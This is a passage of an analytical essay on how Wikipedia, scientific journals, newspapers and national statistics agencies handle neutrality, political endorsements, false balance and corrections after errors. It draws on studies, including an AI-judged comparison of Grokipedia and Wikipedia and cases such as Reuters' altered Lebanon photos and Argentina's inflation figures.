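In March 2025 the ADL published *Editing for Hate*, which alleged that at least 30 editors had worked together to slant articles against Israel. The Foundation rejected its conclusions as unsupported by the data. The pattern the ADL described is hard to interpret, because people who care about the same subject will often edit the same articles and take the same side without coordinating. The ADL also had a grievance, as editors had downgraded it as a source nine months earlier. Still, the possibility of coordination is serious, because four votes can decide a discussion on Wikipedia.

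Two Republican members of Congress, James Comer and Nancy Mace, cited the report when they opened an inquiry in August 2025. Their letter for the House Oversight Committee (2025) also cited research on pro-Russian manipulation. They asked the Foundation for its analyses of organised editing, the Arbitration Committee's records since January 2023, and the names, IP addresses and activity logs of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had acted against.

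Congress may reasonably ask whether foreign governments manipulate a major reference work, but the demand for editors' names is harder to defend. Public argument on Wikipedia depends on volunteers who will take unpopular positions, and many do so only because they are anonymous. *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (University of Technology Sydney, 2025) reports that a conservative American think tank had also planned to "target" editors it accused of antisemitism. *Battle for a soul* (Bri and Smallbones, 2026) reports that the Foundation has since enlarged the human rights team that protects volunteers.

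The Foundation has made its position more awkward by choosing Bernadette Meehan, a veteran of Democratic administrations, as chief executive. In the discussion below *Paris Syndrome* (WWB, 2026), one volunteer wished for a leader with a less partisan background, while another argued that party membership did not disqualify anyone. Few readers know that Meehan does not control the articles.

### One standard for every language

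The Foundation also tried to strengthen neutrality itself. In March 2025 it announced a working group, led by Wales, to recommend common standards for neutrality policies. *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* (JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB, 2025) called this the Foundation's first attempt to drive a review of a core content policy across all languages. Many smaller Wikipedias had no written neutrality policy or just linked to the long English one.

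The group published its draft in June 2026 and invited comments until 15 July. Under the draft, articles should be impartial and summarise the information and points of view in reliable sources, and neither other policies nor a consensus of editors may override these principles. According to Risker, leaders of many small editions had said they lacked the time or experience to write core policies and would welcome something simple. Established editions would not have to change anything.

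Some volunteers were unconvinced. When the Foundation first announced the plan, one warned that central control would make Wikipedia easier to capture, since its independent editions now protect one another. In response to the draft, an editor called ToBeFree wrote that no neutral point of view exists and that "consensus" often amounts to a vote, whose result will naturally differ between languages. These individual comments do not show what most volunteers thought.

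ToBeFree makes a strong practical point. The draft does not mention due weight, and it lets each edition decide which sources are reliable. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, which English editors largely prohibit. Both editions could fully follow the new standard and still publish opposite accounts of the same event.

Small communities may also lack people to notice mistakes. For 18 years, the Italian Wikipedia had an article on the "train of shame", a 1947 incident in which communists supposedly kept a train of Italian refugees from stopping at Bologna. The article included three photographs of other things, one of them a Holocaust train. According to Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones, volunteers removed the photographs only after Nicoletta Bourbaki, a left-wing fact-checking group, published an investigation in October 2025. Wikipedia's openness made the mistake easy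 to correct once somebody looked.

The Foundation also issued guidance to academics who study Wikipedia's neutrality. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) stresses that deliberation among volunteers underpins every part of the project, and researchers who look only at finished articles will miss it. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (2025), a researcher objected that an institution should not set the limits of its own scrutiny, which is a fair complaint even if the advice is good.

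### What studies of slant have found

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu searched about 28,000 articles on American politics for phrases that one party's members of Congress had used much more than the other's, a method Gentzkow and Shapiro had developed for newspapers. Wikipedia's early articles leaned Democratic, but the average later moved close to the centre, mostly because new articles had the opposite slant. Existing articles changed little. In 2018 Greenstein and Zhu compared Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica. Wikipedia's articles were more slanted towards Democrats, but the difference in bias was smaller for articles with more revisions.

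Articles can average near the centre even when one slants Democratic and another Republican, so the average is little help to someone who reads only one of them. The second study also does not prove that revision removes bias, because heavily revised articles tend to be more prominent and may attract better editors.

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues inferred Wikipedia editors' politics from whether they worked more on liberal or conservative articles. A survey suggested that this matched how editors described themselves. Groups with a balance of committed liberals and conservatives produced better articles than groups of like-minded editors, most clearly on politics. The balanced groups also had longer talk-page debates and cited Wikipedia's policies more. This gives some support to settling disputes by argument, and suggests that articles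 could get worse if conservatives leave. However, the study measured quality by Wikipedia's own standards and did not measure neutrality. Editors also chose their own articles, so the mix of politics may not have caused the higher quality.

David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), for the conservative Manhattan Institute, used a language model to rate the sentiment of passages that mention public figures. It found a mild to moderate tendency for passages about right-of-centre figures to be more negative. The pattern held for American presidents, senators and Supreme Court justices, among others, but not for British members of parliament. Negative sentiment does not prove bias, because an accurate article about a politician with a criminal conviction will sound worse than one about a politician without one. A slant in the sources would also produce this pattern, even if editors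 followed the neutrality policy perfectly. The study cannot separate these causes, though the pattern's consistency across several American groups is hard to explain entirely by the conduct of a few individuals.

### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia without editors

Elon Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia". In October 2025, his company xAI launched a rival, Grokipedia, whose articles are written by its AI model, Grok. In March 2026, the English Wikipedia's editors voted by a large majority to prohibit AI-generated text.

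In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on politicians. From 9,752 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023, they kept 1,394 who had suitable articles in both. They used experts' ratings of each politician's party on nine subjects, such as economics, immigration and gay rights, to represent the politician's views. Four AI models rated every article on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

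All four judges found Wikipedia neutral more often, including Grok, which was judging its own work.

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% | 19.5 |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% | 5.5 |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% | 4.4 |

The result has the same direction whichever model is the judge, but its size varies. The average difference is 9.2 points, or 5.8 without Claude. Claude found bias in three-quarters of all the articles, and DeepSeek in about one in eight. All four models gave an article exactly the same rating only 24 per cent of the time, though they seldom disagreed about which way it leaned.

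The two encyclopedias favoured different politicians. A politician whose party was one standard deviation further to the right on economics scored 0.22 points higher on Grokipedia, while economic views made no significant difference on Wikipedia. One standard deviation more support for gay rights was associated with a score 0.08 points higher on Wikipedia and 0.10 points lower on Grokipedia. These effects are modest on a five-point scale. Ideology reportedly explained 22 per cent of the variation in Grokipedia's scores and 6 per cent in Wikipedia's, but both figures are probably too high because the calculation also included differences in strictness between the judges.

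Wikipedia may have had some advantage, since the researchers based their definition of neutrality on its policy. When they repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without the definition, 86 per cent of the ratings did not change. Removing the definition would not remove any advantage from the models' training, however. Language models generally learn from text that includes Wikipedia, so its style may be part of what they rate as neutral. The study did not check the ratings against human judges, and a politically balanced panel of readers would be the obvious next step.

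The audit is fairly good evidence that replacing volunteers with a model did not remove political slant. It is weaker evidence on whether Wikipedia is neutral, since the judges found bias in 30 per cent of its articles too.

### Readers who never open the talk page

Pew's and YouGov's surveys of trust by party cover news outlets, not encyclopedias, so they don't measure how much Republicans and Democrats differ in their trust of Wikipedia. A gap seems likely, because Republican politicians and conservative media have often attacked the site, but any estimate of its size, or of whether it has grown since the disputes of 2025 and 2026, would be a guess.

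Some evidence suggests that seeing the record of an article's editing can affect how much people trust it. In *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?* (2008), Aniket Kittur, Bongwon Suh and Ed Chi showed readers a visual summary of an article's stability and its editors' behaviour, which significantly changed how trustworthy they found the article. But ordinary readers have to look for this information themselves.

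Most readers learn of a Wikipedia dispute from journalists, who can use the public record against Wikipedia as easily as for it. Jewish Journal could print Roe's headcount and his reasons because he had posted them, and its readers probably trusted the Wikipedia article less as a result. Editors meeting privately might have reached the same decision by an equally narrow majority without the public knowing. Openness therefore exposes an arbiter to criticism that a secretive one escapes, but it also lets critics base their complaints on what editors actually did.

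An experiment could test whether the record makes sceptics more trusting. Researchers could show Republicans and Democrats the same contested article, give a random half of each group a short, fair summary of the arguments behind its wording, and compare trust between those who saw the summary and those who didn't. Trust might rise if the summary convinced readers that the other side had been heard, but it might fall if the summary revealed a 31–27 split. People who get Wikipedia's wording through an AI chatbot are the least likely to see the record. Semafor notes that chatbots draw much of their information from Wikipedia, and a user who reads only the chatbot's answer may never learn that editors argued about the wording.

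## Deciding when to take a position and when to report both sides

Wikipedia's editors argued for months over whether an article should call Israel's campaign in Gaza a genocide in the encyclopedia's own voice. Other arbiters face similar choices, often without a written policy. An arbiter that takes a side on a question its expertise cannot settle may lose the trust of people on the other side. But it misinforms everybody if it presents both sides as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one, an error known as false balance.

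### Nature endorses Joe Biden

Before the 2020 US election, the British scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden. It criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic and his decisions to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Nature's editors know a lot about viruses and climate research, but choosing a president also involves taxes, courts and foreign policy.

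Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden affected the journal's reputation. Zhang preregistered the experiment and recruited 4,260 American adults in July and August 2021. A random half read a summary of the endorsement, while the rest read about Nature's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

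The table shows how the endorsement changed their trust, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

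The two camps initially differed by 0.39 standard deviations on how well informed they thought Nature was, and the endorsement widened that gap to 1.35. In an audience split evenly between them, average trust on this question would have fallen by 0.37 standard deviations.

Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, and Americans were searching for news of it in record numbers. Participants could choose articles from Nature, the Mayo Clinic, news websites, any combination of these, or none. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37.1 per cent asked for Nature's article. Reading about the endorsement cut that share by 14.2 percentage points. Biden supporters' requests did not change significantly. Some of the Trump supporters who passed over Nature may have got the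 same facts from the Mayo Clinic, but Nature had lost the chance to inform them.

The experiment shows how an endorsement can affect people who read about it, but it didn't measure how Nature's endorsement affected the country. Zhang questioned people only once, so the effect may have faded. The summary also combined criticism of Trump's record with a recommendation to vote for Biden, and the experiment can't show which of them caused the damage.

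Later experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond one journal or one election. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 6,281 people, using endorsements from 2020 and 2024. Roger Pielke Jr., a science policy scholar and critic of such endorsements, writes in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that some participants read a neutral description of a journal, while others read the same description with excerpts from its endorsement. He reports that trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives, while liberals hardly reacted. An arbiter that endorses a candidate may therefore lose the trust of people who belong to neither camp.

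Nature defended its endorsement after Zhang's results came out. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) reports that the journal acknowledged the endorsement could reduce trust but replied that "inaction has costs, too". It judged that Trump's record had made silence impossible, and it promised to keep speaking out when the occasion demanded.

That is a reasonable defence if speaking out does some good. But Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of how Biden or Trump would handle the pandemic or use science, its subjects. Participants read it nine months after the election, when most had probably made up their minds, so it might have persuaded a few more people before the vote. Nature could also argue that it had a duty to speak whether or not it persuaded anyone. But a campaigning organisation can risk losing the trust of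 Trump's supporters more easily than a journal that wants them to believe its papers on vaccines. Nature endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, and so did Scientific American's *Vote for Kamala Harris to Support Science, Health and the Environment*, the second endorsement in that magazine's 179 years.

An institution can even lose its usefulness on an issue because its members have taken a side. Pielke once asked Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, why it never studied President Reagan's planned "Star Wars" missile defence system. Press answered that about 60 per cent of the Academy's members had signed a petition against it. He believed politicians would have dismissed any report, even one by a balanced committee, because the Academy seemed to have taken a side already.

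### Scientists who post about politics

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they take sides. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, found that 44 per cent of nearly 98,000 US academics on Twitter had taken a position on at least one of five political issues between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7 per cent of other American users. The researchers then showed 1,700 Americans invented profiles of scientists, with posts based on real tweets, and asked how credible each scientist was.

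| Scientist's posts | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Neutral scientists were the most trusted overall partly because the audience was politically mixed. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally, and Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican ones. A scientist who wanted only one party's trust would have had little reason to stay neutral.

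Scientists could also lose credibility when they shared only research. In a further test with profiles of economists, Republicans found economists less credible if they shared research that conflicted with Republican views, and less credible still if they also signalled left-wing politics. But Alabrese and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little credibility by advocating particular policies, unless the policy was nuclear power. Supporting a policy may damage credibility less than supporting a party, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

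### When balance misleads

Staying neutral is the wrong response when the evidence has settled a question. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Of 636 randomly sampled news articles, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Of these, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35 per cent gave both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6 per cent gave only the human contribution, and 6 per cent stressed doubts about it.

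Some simple arithmetic shows why equal attention can mislead. Later studies found that 97 per cent of relevant experts agreed that humans contribute to climate change. If a reporter picked two of these experts at random, they would disagree with each other only

2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 5.8 per cent

of the time. Now take a reader who thinks it equally likely that 97 per cent of experts agree and that they are evenly split. In the second case, two random experts would disagree half the time. If the reader mistakes the two experts in an article for a random pair, the probability of a consensus drops from 50 per cent to 0.058 ÷ (0.058 + 0.5), or about 10 per cent. A reader who knows that reporters always look for an opponent would learn nothing from the pairing and stay at 50 per cent.

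Real readers probably fall somewhere between these two. Boykoff and Boykoff counted articles and did not measure beliefs. The blog Inkstain objected that surveys had repeatedly shown that Americans accepted the scientific consensus anyway. That weakens the claim that balanced coverage left the public uninformed, though people might have accepted the consensus sooner, or more firmly, without that coverage.

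Newspapers have since largely stopped giving false balance on the causes of climate change. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, examined 17 newspaper sources in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90 per cent described them accurately, 150 (6 per cent) gave false balance, and 113 denied climate change or played down the human role. The two studies covered different newspapers, and the later one included letters and editorials, so the figures of 53 and 6 per cent are not exactly comparable. But the drop is large enough that writers should stop citing the 2004 figure as a description of current coverage, which McAllister and colleagues complain many still do.

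Declaring a question settled too early is also a mistake, as PolitiFact found with its article on the origin of the coronavirus. Wikipedia's due weight rule handles this risk better than a simple verdict does, because editors can give a minority view more space as it gains support in reliable sources.

### The Washington Post stops endorsing candidates

On 25 October 2024, less than two weeks before the election, the Washington Post announced that it would not endorse anyone for president that year or in future elections. Its editorial board had already drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, but Jeff Bezos, the newspaper's owner, blocked it, according to *Over 200,000 subscribers flee 'Washington Post' after Bezos blocks Harris endorsement* (Folkenflik, 2024).

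Bezos said he wanted to avoid a "perception of bias", which fits what Zhang found about endorsements. But he owned Amazon and the space company Blue Origin, whose executives met Trump on the day of the announcement. Bezos wrote that he had not known about the meeting and that there was "no quid pro quo of any kind" (Michigan Public, 2024). He had not interfered with the newspaper's coverage of Trump's first presidency or of his own businesses.

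Many readers did not believe him. By the following Wednesday at least 250,000 people, about a tenth of the Post's digital subscribers, had cancelled, according to Bauder (2024), in *Washington Post report*. The figure came from the newspaper's own reporters, and the company would not confirm it. Several columnists resigned, and nearly a third of the editorial board stepped down. Maher (2024), in *Washington Post’s non-endorsement could cost title $20m+ in lost online subs*, estimated the lost revenue at more than $20 million a year.

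Their suspicion was understandable. Suppose a reader at first thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Bezos would stop endorsements only on principle, and a 10 per cent chance that he would do so to please Trump. An owner acting on principle could choose any of the 48 months between elections, so the chance of picking the last one is about 2 per cent. An owner worried about the winner might well wait, so the reader puts that chance at 50 per cent. After the announcement, the probability that Bezos acted on principle is

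(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 26 per cent.

This may be unfair to Bezos, because an owner might not think about endorsements until one comes to him. If that raises the chance that a principled owner would act in the final month to 25 per cent, the reader should still be 82 per cent confident that he acted on principle. Outsiders could not tell which assumption was right, and Bezos could have avoided this doubt by announcing the same rule a year or two earlier.

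The Post lost the confidence of many people who had trusted it, with no sign of comparable gains elsewhere. But the cancellations do not show that cross-party trust in the newspaper fell. People who cancel because it did not endorse Harris are mostly her supporters, and a Republican who began to think better of the Post would not show up in the number of cancellations. Subscribers may also have been angrier at Bezos than at the reporters whose work they stopped paying for.

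### A working rule

An arbiter can avoid most of these mistakes by separating questions of fact from questions of value. It should state the evidence and its strength on questions of fact, and describe the main positions on questions of value without choosing between them. It should also publish this rule before a case arises, when nobody knows which side the rule will help.

Under this rule, Nature could have reported how many Americans had died of Covid-19 and what research showed about the government's response, but left readers to decide how to vote. The newspapers could have stated that humans were warming the climate and described the argument over what to do about it.

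Zhang's results give some support to announcing the rule early. The endorsement did two to three times as much damage among Trump supporters who had thought Nature very unlikely to endorse a candidate as among those who were sure it had endorsed one. But some who expected the endorsement may already have lowered their opinion of the journal, so announcing it in advance might not have kept their trust.

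The rule also will not make unwelcome facts popular. Economists in the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues lost credibility with some readers just by sharing research. An arbiter has to accept that loss of credibility, because it is useless if it hides its findings. It can usually avoid the loss that comes from recommending a candidate.

Some words combine a fact with a judgement, as Reuters found with "terrorist". An arbiter can often separate the two by describing what the person did.

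### Does a policy "work"?

Whether a policy works is not purely a question of fact, though people often argue as if it were. Imagine a city that starts charging drivers £10 a day to enter its centre. A year later traffic has fallen by 12 per cent, while traffic in a similar city without a charge has fallen by 4 per cent. The charge appears to have cut traffic by about 8 percentage points, if the two cities would otherwise have followed the same trend. But a cleaner who drives in 220 days a year, before the buses start running, pays £2,200.

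Supporters of a council's traffic policy may say it works because it reduces traffic, while opponents say it fails because it takes too much from low-paid workers. They could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the policy works. An arbiter should report both effects, explain how uncertain they are, and say that the verdict depends on how much each effect matters. If the council had promised to cut traffic by 15 per cent and traffic fell by less, the arbiter could also say plainly that the council missed its target.

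Choosing which effects to report is partly a value judgment. An article that reported only the effects on traffic would favour the supporters, even if every figure was right. Before anyone has seen the data, the arbiter could reduce this problem by asking both sides which results they would count, much as General Motors and the car workers' union agreed on a price index in advance.

Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles about what to do about global warming and found that 78 per cent gave roughly equal attention to approaches ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. They called this bias too, because scientists had agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary. Their evidence included a 1990 declaration by climate scientists that urged countries to act at once, and a 1992 treaty that 160 countries signed.

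But a treaty is a political agreement, not a scientific finding. How much a voluntary programme would cut emissions is a question of fact, and a reporter who let an official exaggerate the effect would be guilty of false balance. How much people should pay now to reduce risks to later generations is a question of value, on which climate scientists have no special authority. The 78 per cent probably includes articles about both kinds of question, so it cannot show how much of the coverage was biased.

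Each side also has an incentive to move the boundary between fact and opinion. People losing the argument about evidence may call it a matter of opinion, while people with most of the experts behind them may present their preferences as science. An arbiter can test either claim by asking what result would change that side's mind. Supporters of the traffic charge might still want it if traffic had not fallen, perhaps because it pays for buses. In that case, a better traffic study will not settle the dispute.

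## Correcting errors and rebuilding trust after a failure

Even an arbiter that carefully separates facts from values will publish some things that are wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause. After an honest mistake, it can publish a correction, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does when it revises its job counts. If an employee faked something, the arbiter also has to remove that person and fix the checks that failed to catch it. If the arbiter's leaders ordered the falsehood, they are unlikely to correct it, so outsiders have to expose it and new leaders have to replace them.

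### What a published correction does to trust

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) tested in *The Corrections Dilemma* whether a news outlet loses trust when it admits a mistake. They showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State. Some people then saw the CBC retract the story, some saw an outsider question it, some saw both, and some saw neither. The table compares each of the other groups with the people who saw neither, on four-point scales.

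| What people saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction only | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outsider's criticism only | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The CBC's retraction cut the share who believed the story from 63 to 19 per cent and slightly reduced trust in the broadcaster. That comparison assumes that nobody would otherwise have found out the story was wrong. Once an outsider had criticised the story, retracting it lowered trust in the CBC by only a further 0.08 points and made beliefs 0.41 points more accurate. Trust fell most among people who had trusted the media most, who in the United States are mainly Democrats. But few Americans know the CBC well, and the story did not divide the parties, so a retraction by CNN or Fox News might have a different effect.

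Other experiments found small effects or none. *Explain Yourself* (de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn, 2026), a study of 178 readers, found that corrections to science articles made the author seem less expert, but explaining why corrections are valuable raised trust in the author and the article. *Continued memory for misinformation, continued trust in the sources that spread it* found in two experiments with spoken news reports that sources who corrected themselves were trusted as much as those who did not.

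A serious error can reduce trust much more. Dawson, Bista and colleagues (2025), in *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, ran three experiments with 2,951 Republicans and Democrats. Some read that a public health agency had confidently given out wrong information and later withdrawn or reversed it. They trusted the agency less than other participants did, by 0.39, 0.34 and 1.32 points on a seven-point scale. The largest loss came in the experiment that described the agency as sharing the participant's politics, though that experiment differed from the others in several ways. Rival sources gained no trust from the agency's mistake. Participants read about the error and the retraction together, so the experiments cannot show how much damage each did.

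A promise to work differently may matter more than an apology. In *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021), 337 German speakers read an interview with an invented psychologist. He either doubted or defended one of his old studies, and either accepted or rejected reforms to his methods. On a six-point scale of integrity and goodwill, he scored 3.83 when he admitted doubts but rejected reform, and 4.84 when he defended the study but promised major reforms.

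It also seems to help if the source of an error corrects it. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people talked to a chatbot that gave them a false health claim. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when a second, "expert" chatbot corrected it, and 4.76 when a web page did. Every participant saw a correction, so the study cannot show whether self-correction preserved all of the original trust.

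### The altered photographs from Lebanon

In August 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese freelance photographer Adnan Hajj sent Reuters a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air raid. He had copied parts of the smoke to make it look thicker, and a Reuters editor passed the picture on to clients. The conservative blog Little Green Footballs soon questioned it. A Reuters photographer in Canada read the post and alerted his editors, according to Pinsent Masons' *Reuters reacts to doctored photos*.

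Reuters dropped Hajj and found a second altered picture, which showed an Israeli jet releasing three flares instead of one (Press Gazette, *Reuters says second Lebanon picture was faked*, 2006). It then withdrew all 920 of his photographs. This protected customers from any other fakes but made it harder for outsiders to look for them. EPUK's *Reuters reveal Hajj fallout* noted that Reuters's editor-in-chief, David Schlesinger, did not say whether anyone had examined all 920. Hajj denied altering the picture of the jet.

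Critics saw political bias because both changes made Israeli military action look more dramatic. UPR's *Reuters retracts altered Beirut photo* (2006) reported that Garry Hershorn, a Reuters photo editor, thought Hajj was only trying to improve a picture. Two photographs are not enough to establish his motive, but Reuters did not need to know it, because its rules forbade the alterations either way.

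Hajj had deceived Reuters, but his editors had also missed some clumsy copying, so Reuters changed its supervision as well as getting rid of him. It dismissed its chief photographer for the Middle East, according to The Independent. Reuters (2007) announced a successor and tighter editing, with only senior photo editors handling sensitive images. In a speech quoted by Little Green Footballs' *Reuters CEO on Adnan Hajj Scandal*, Reuters's chief executive also said that the agency was working with Adobe and Canon on storing a permanent record of changes in each image file.

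### Britain's failing labour survey

Honest failures can also build up slowly. A 2007 law created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than ministers. The Authority oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, checks the quality of official figures. The law gave the ONS more protection from politicians, but the ONS still depended on people answering its surveys.

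The Labour Force Survey supplies Britain's unemployment rate. Its response rate fell from nearly 40 per cent before the pandemic to about 17 per cent in 2023. If the Office for National Statistics had contacted the same number of households throughout, random error would have grown by about half (√(40 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.5). The lower response rate could also have increased bias. Suppose that 4 per cent of the people who answer are unemployed, compared with 5 per cent of those who do not. At a 40 per cent response rate the raw survey understates unemployment by 0.6 points, and at 17 per cent by 0.83 points. Statisticians can reduce this bias by giving some answers more weight, but only if they know how the missing people differ.

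In October 2023 the ONS suspended its usual estimates from the survey. Staff had noticed the falling response rates by March 2020, but the board's minutes recorded no concern until September 2023, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of parliamentary evidence. Witnesses said the board had received an "overly rosy picture". Sir Ian Diamond, who had led the ONS as national statistician, blamed underfunding and an overlong online questionnaire, among other things.

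Sir Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, reviewed the ONS in 2025 and concluded that it had caused most of its problems itself. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Systemic Review of Economic Statistics produced by ONS* summarises his finding that an interest in new methods and topical questions had drawn attention away from less exciting core statistics. Inman (2025) reported in *Scathing report on ONS failings recommends £10m overhaul* that Devereux also expected the ONS to have to revise past figures. During the review, Diamond retired because of ill health. The government took Devereux's advice and split Diamond's job in two, creating the post of permanent secretary to run the organisation.

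The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Action Expected from ONS* found that the survey's troubles had damaged users' confidence, although the quality problems did not affect all of the ONS's work. The wider public seems to have noticed much less. In a 2023 poll by the National Centre for Social Research, close to nine in ten people with an opinion trusted ONS statistics. The poll was too early to show any effect of Devereux's criticisms, but response rates had already been falling for years.

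### Argentina's inflation figures

Argentina's statistics institute, INDEC, published false figures because the government wanted them. In 2007 the government sent Guillermo Moreno, its secretary of internal trade, to tell INDEC's staff that their figures "had better not show inflation shooting up", according to The Economist's *Argentina’s inflation problem* (2012). Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, says she lost her job for refusing to manipulate the data (GlobalCapital's *Wrong number*). Her replacement was close to Moreno.

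INDEC put inflation in 2007 at 8.5 per cent, down from 9.8 per cent the year before, while private estimates ranged from 17 to 22 per cent (MercoPress' *The inflation data no one understands* (2008)). If the private estimates were right, wages that followed the official index lost 7 to 11 per cent of their purchasing power that year.

The economist Alberto Cavallo provided the best independent check. For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), he collected prices from the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, online prices rose at about the official rate, but in Argentina they rose at nearly three times the official rate. The match in the other four countries makes it unlikely that his method exaggerated inflation.

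The government fined several economists who published their own inflation estimates, so opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began publishing an average of private estimates. In 2012 The Economist stopped printing INDEC's inflation rate. Its editors argued in a leader, reposted by Artepolítica, that readers were better served by "a credible unofficial figure than a bogus official one". In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina, the first member it had censured over inaccurate data.

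INDEC introduced a new index in 2014 but remained under the same political control. It reported inflation of 23.9 per cent that year, while the opposition's average was 38.5 per cent. Real change began after Mauricio Macri won the presidency in late 2015 and appointed Jorge Todesca, one of the economists the previous government had fined, to run INDEC. Todesca suspended the price index, launched a rebuilt one in June 2016, and warned users to treat figures from 2007 to 2015 with caution. INDEC also recalculated GDP, revising 2009 from slight growth to a fall of about 6 per cent. The IMF lifted its censure in November 2016.

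A new dispute began in February 2026, when President Javier Milei's government postponed an updated price index based on more recent spending habits, and INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, left. In August, INDEC employees complained that the government had blocked the update for 184 days (El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo*). In September, Milei disputed the institute's figures on economic activity. His spokesman accepted that INDEC's methods needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was approaching (Ámbito's *INDEC*). In November, the cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, called the existing index "robust" (Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026)).

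Delaying a method for political reasons is a bad sign, but the gap between the estimates is much smaller than it was in 2007. Qualy, a private consultancy, estimated that prices had risen by 344.3 per cent since December 2023 under the postponed method, 15.5 points more than under the current one (El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*). The postponed method therefore puts the price level only 3.6 per cent higher after more than two years (444.3 ÷ 428.8). In 2007, the private estimates implied a gap of 8 to 12 per cent after one year. Jueguen's *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%* (2026) reports that the official inflation rate for July 2026, 2.1 per cent, was also close to market forecasts, though well below the city of Buenos Aires's figure.

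### The Greek statistician who revised the deficit

Andreas Georgiou got into trouble for correcting Greece's deficit figures. He left the IMF to run the Greek statistical agency, ELSTAT, in August 2010, when years of unreliable data had made "Greek statistics" a byword for fraud. In April of that year, Eurostat had put Greece's 2009 deficit at 13.6 per cent of GDP but had reservations about the data. In November, ELSTAT raised the figure to 15.4 per cent, and Eurostat accepted it.

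Two former ELSTAT board members claimed that Georgiou and others had conspired with Eurostat to raise the deficit from 12 to 15.4 per cent, so that Greece might have to accept a programme of budget cuts (Greek Reporter). Greece had agreed to its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou arrived, which counts against this claim. A larger deficit could still have justified harsher terms later, but reporting one would have been a crime only if the figures were false.

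Eurostat checked and accepted the data produced under Georgiou and his methods 18 times, according to the American Statistical Association's *Eight Years of Government Persecution of Greek Statistician* (2021). The eurozone's finance ministers also declared "full confidence" in the figures, including the one for 2009. Greek governments themselves kept using his figures and methods to obtain loans and debt relief, as Bruegel's *The European Union must defend Andreas Georgiou* pointed out.

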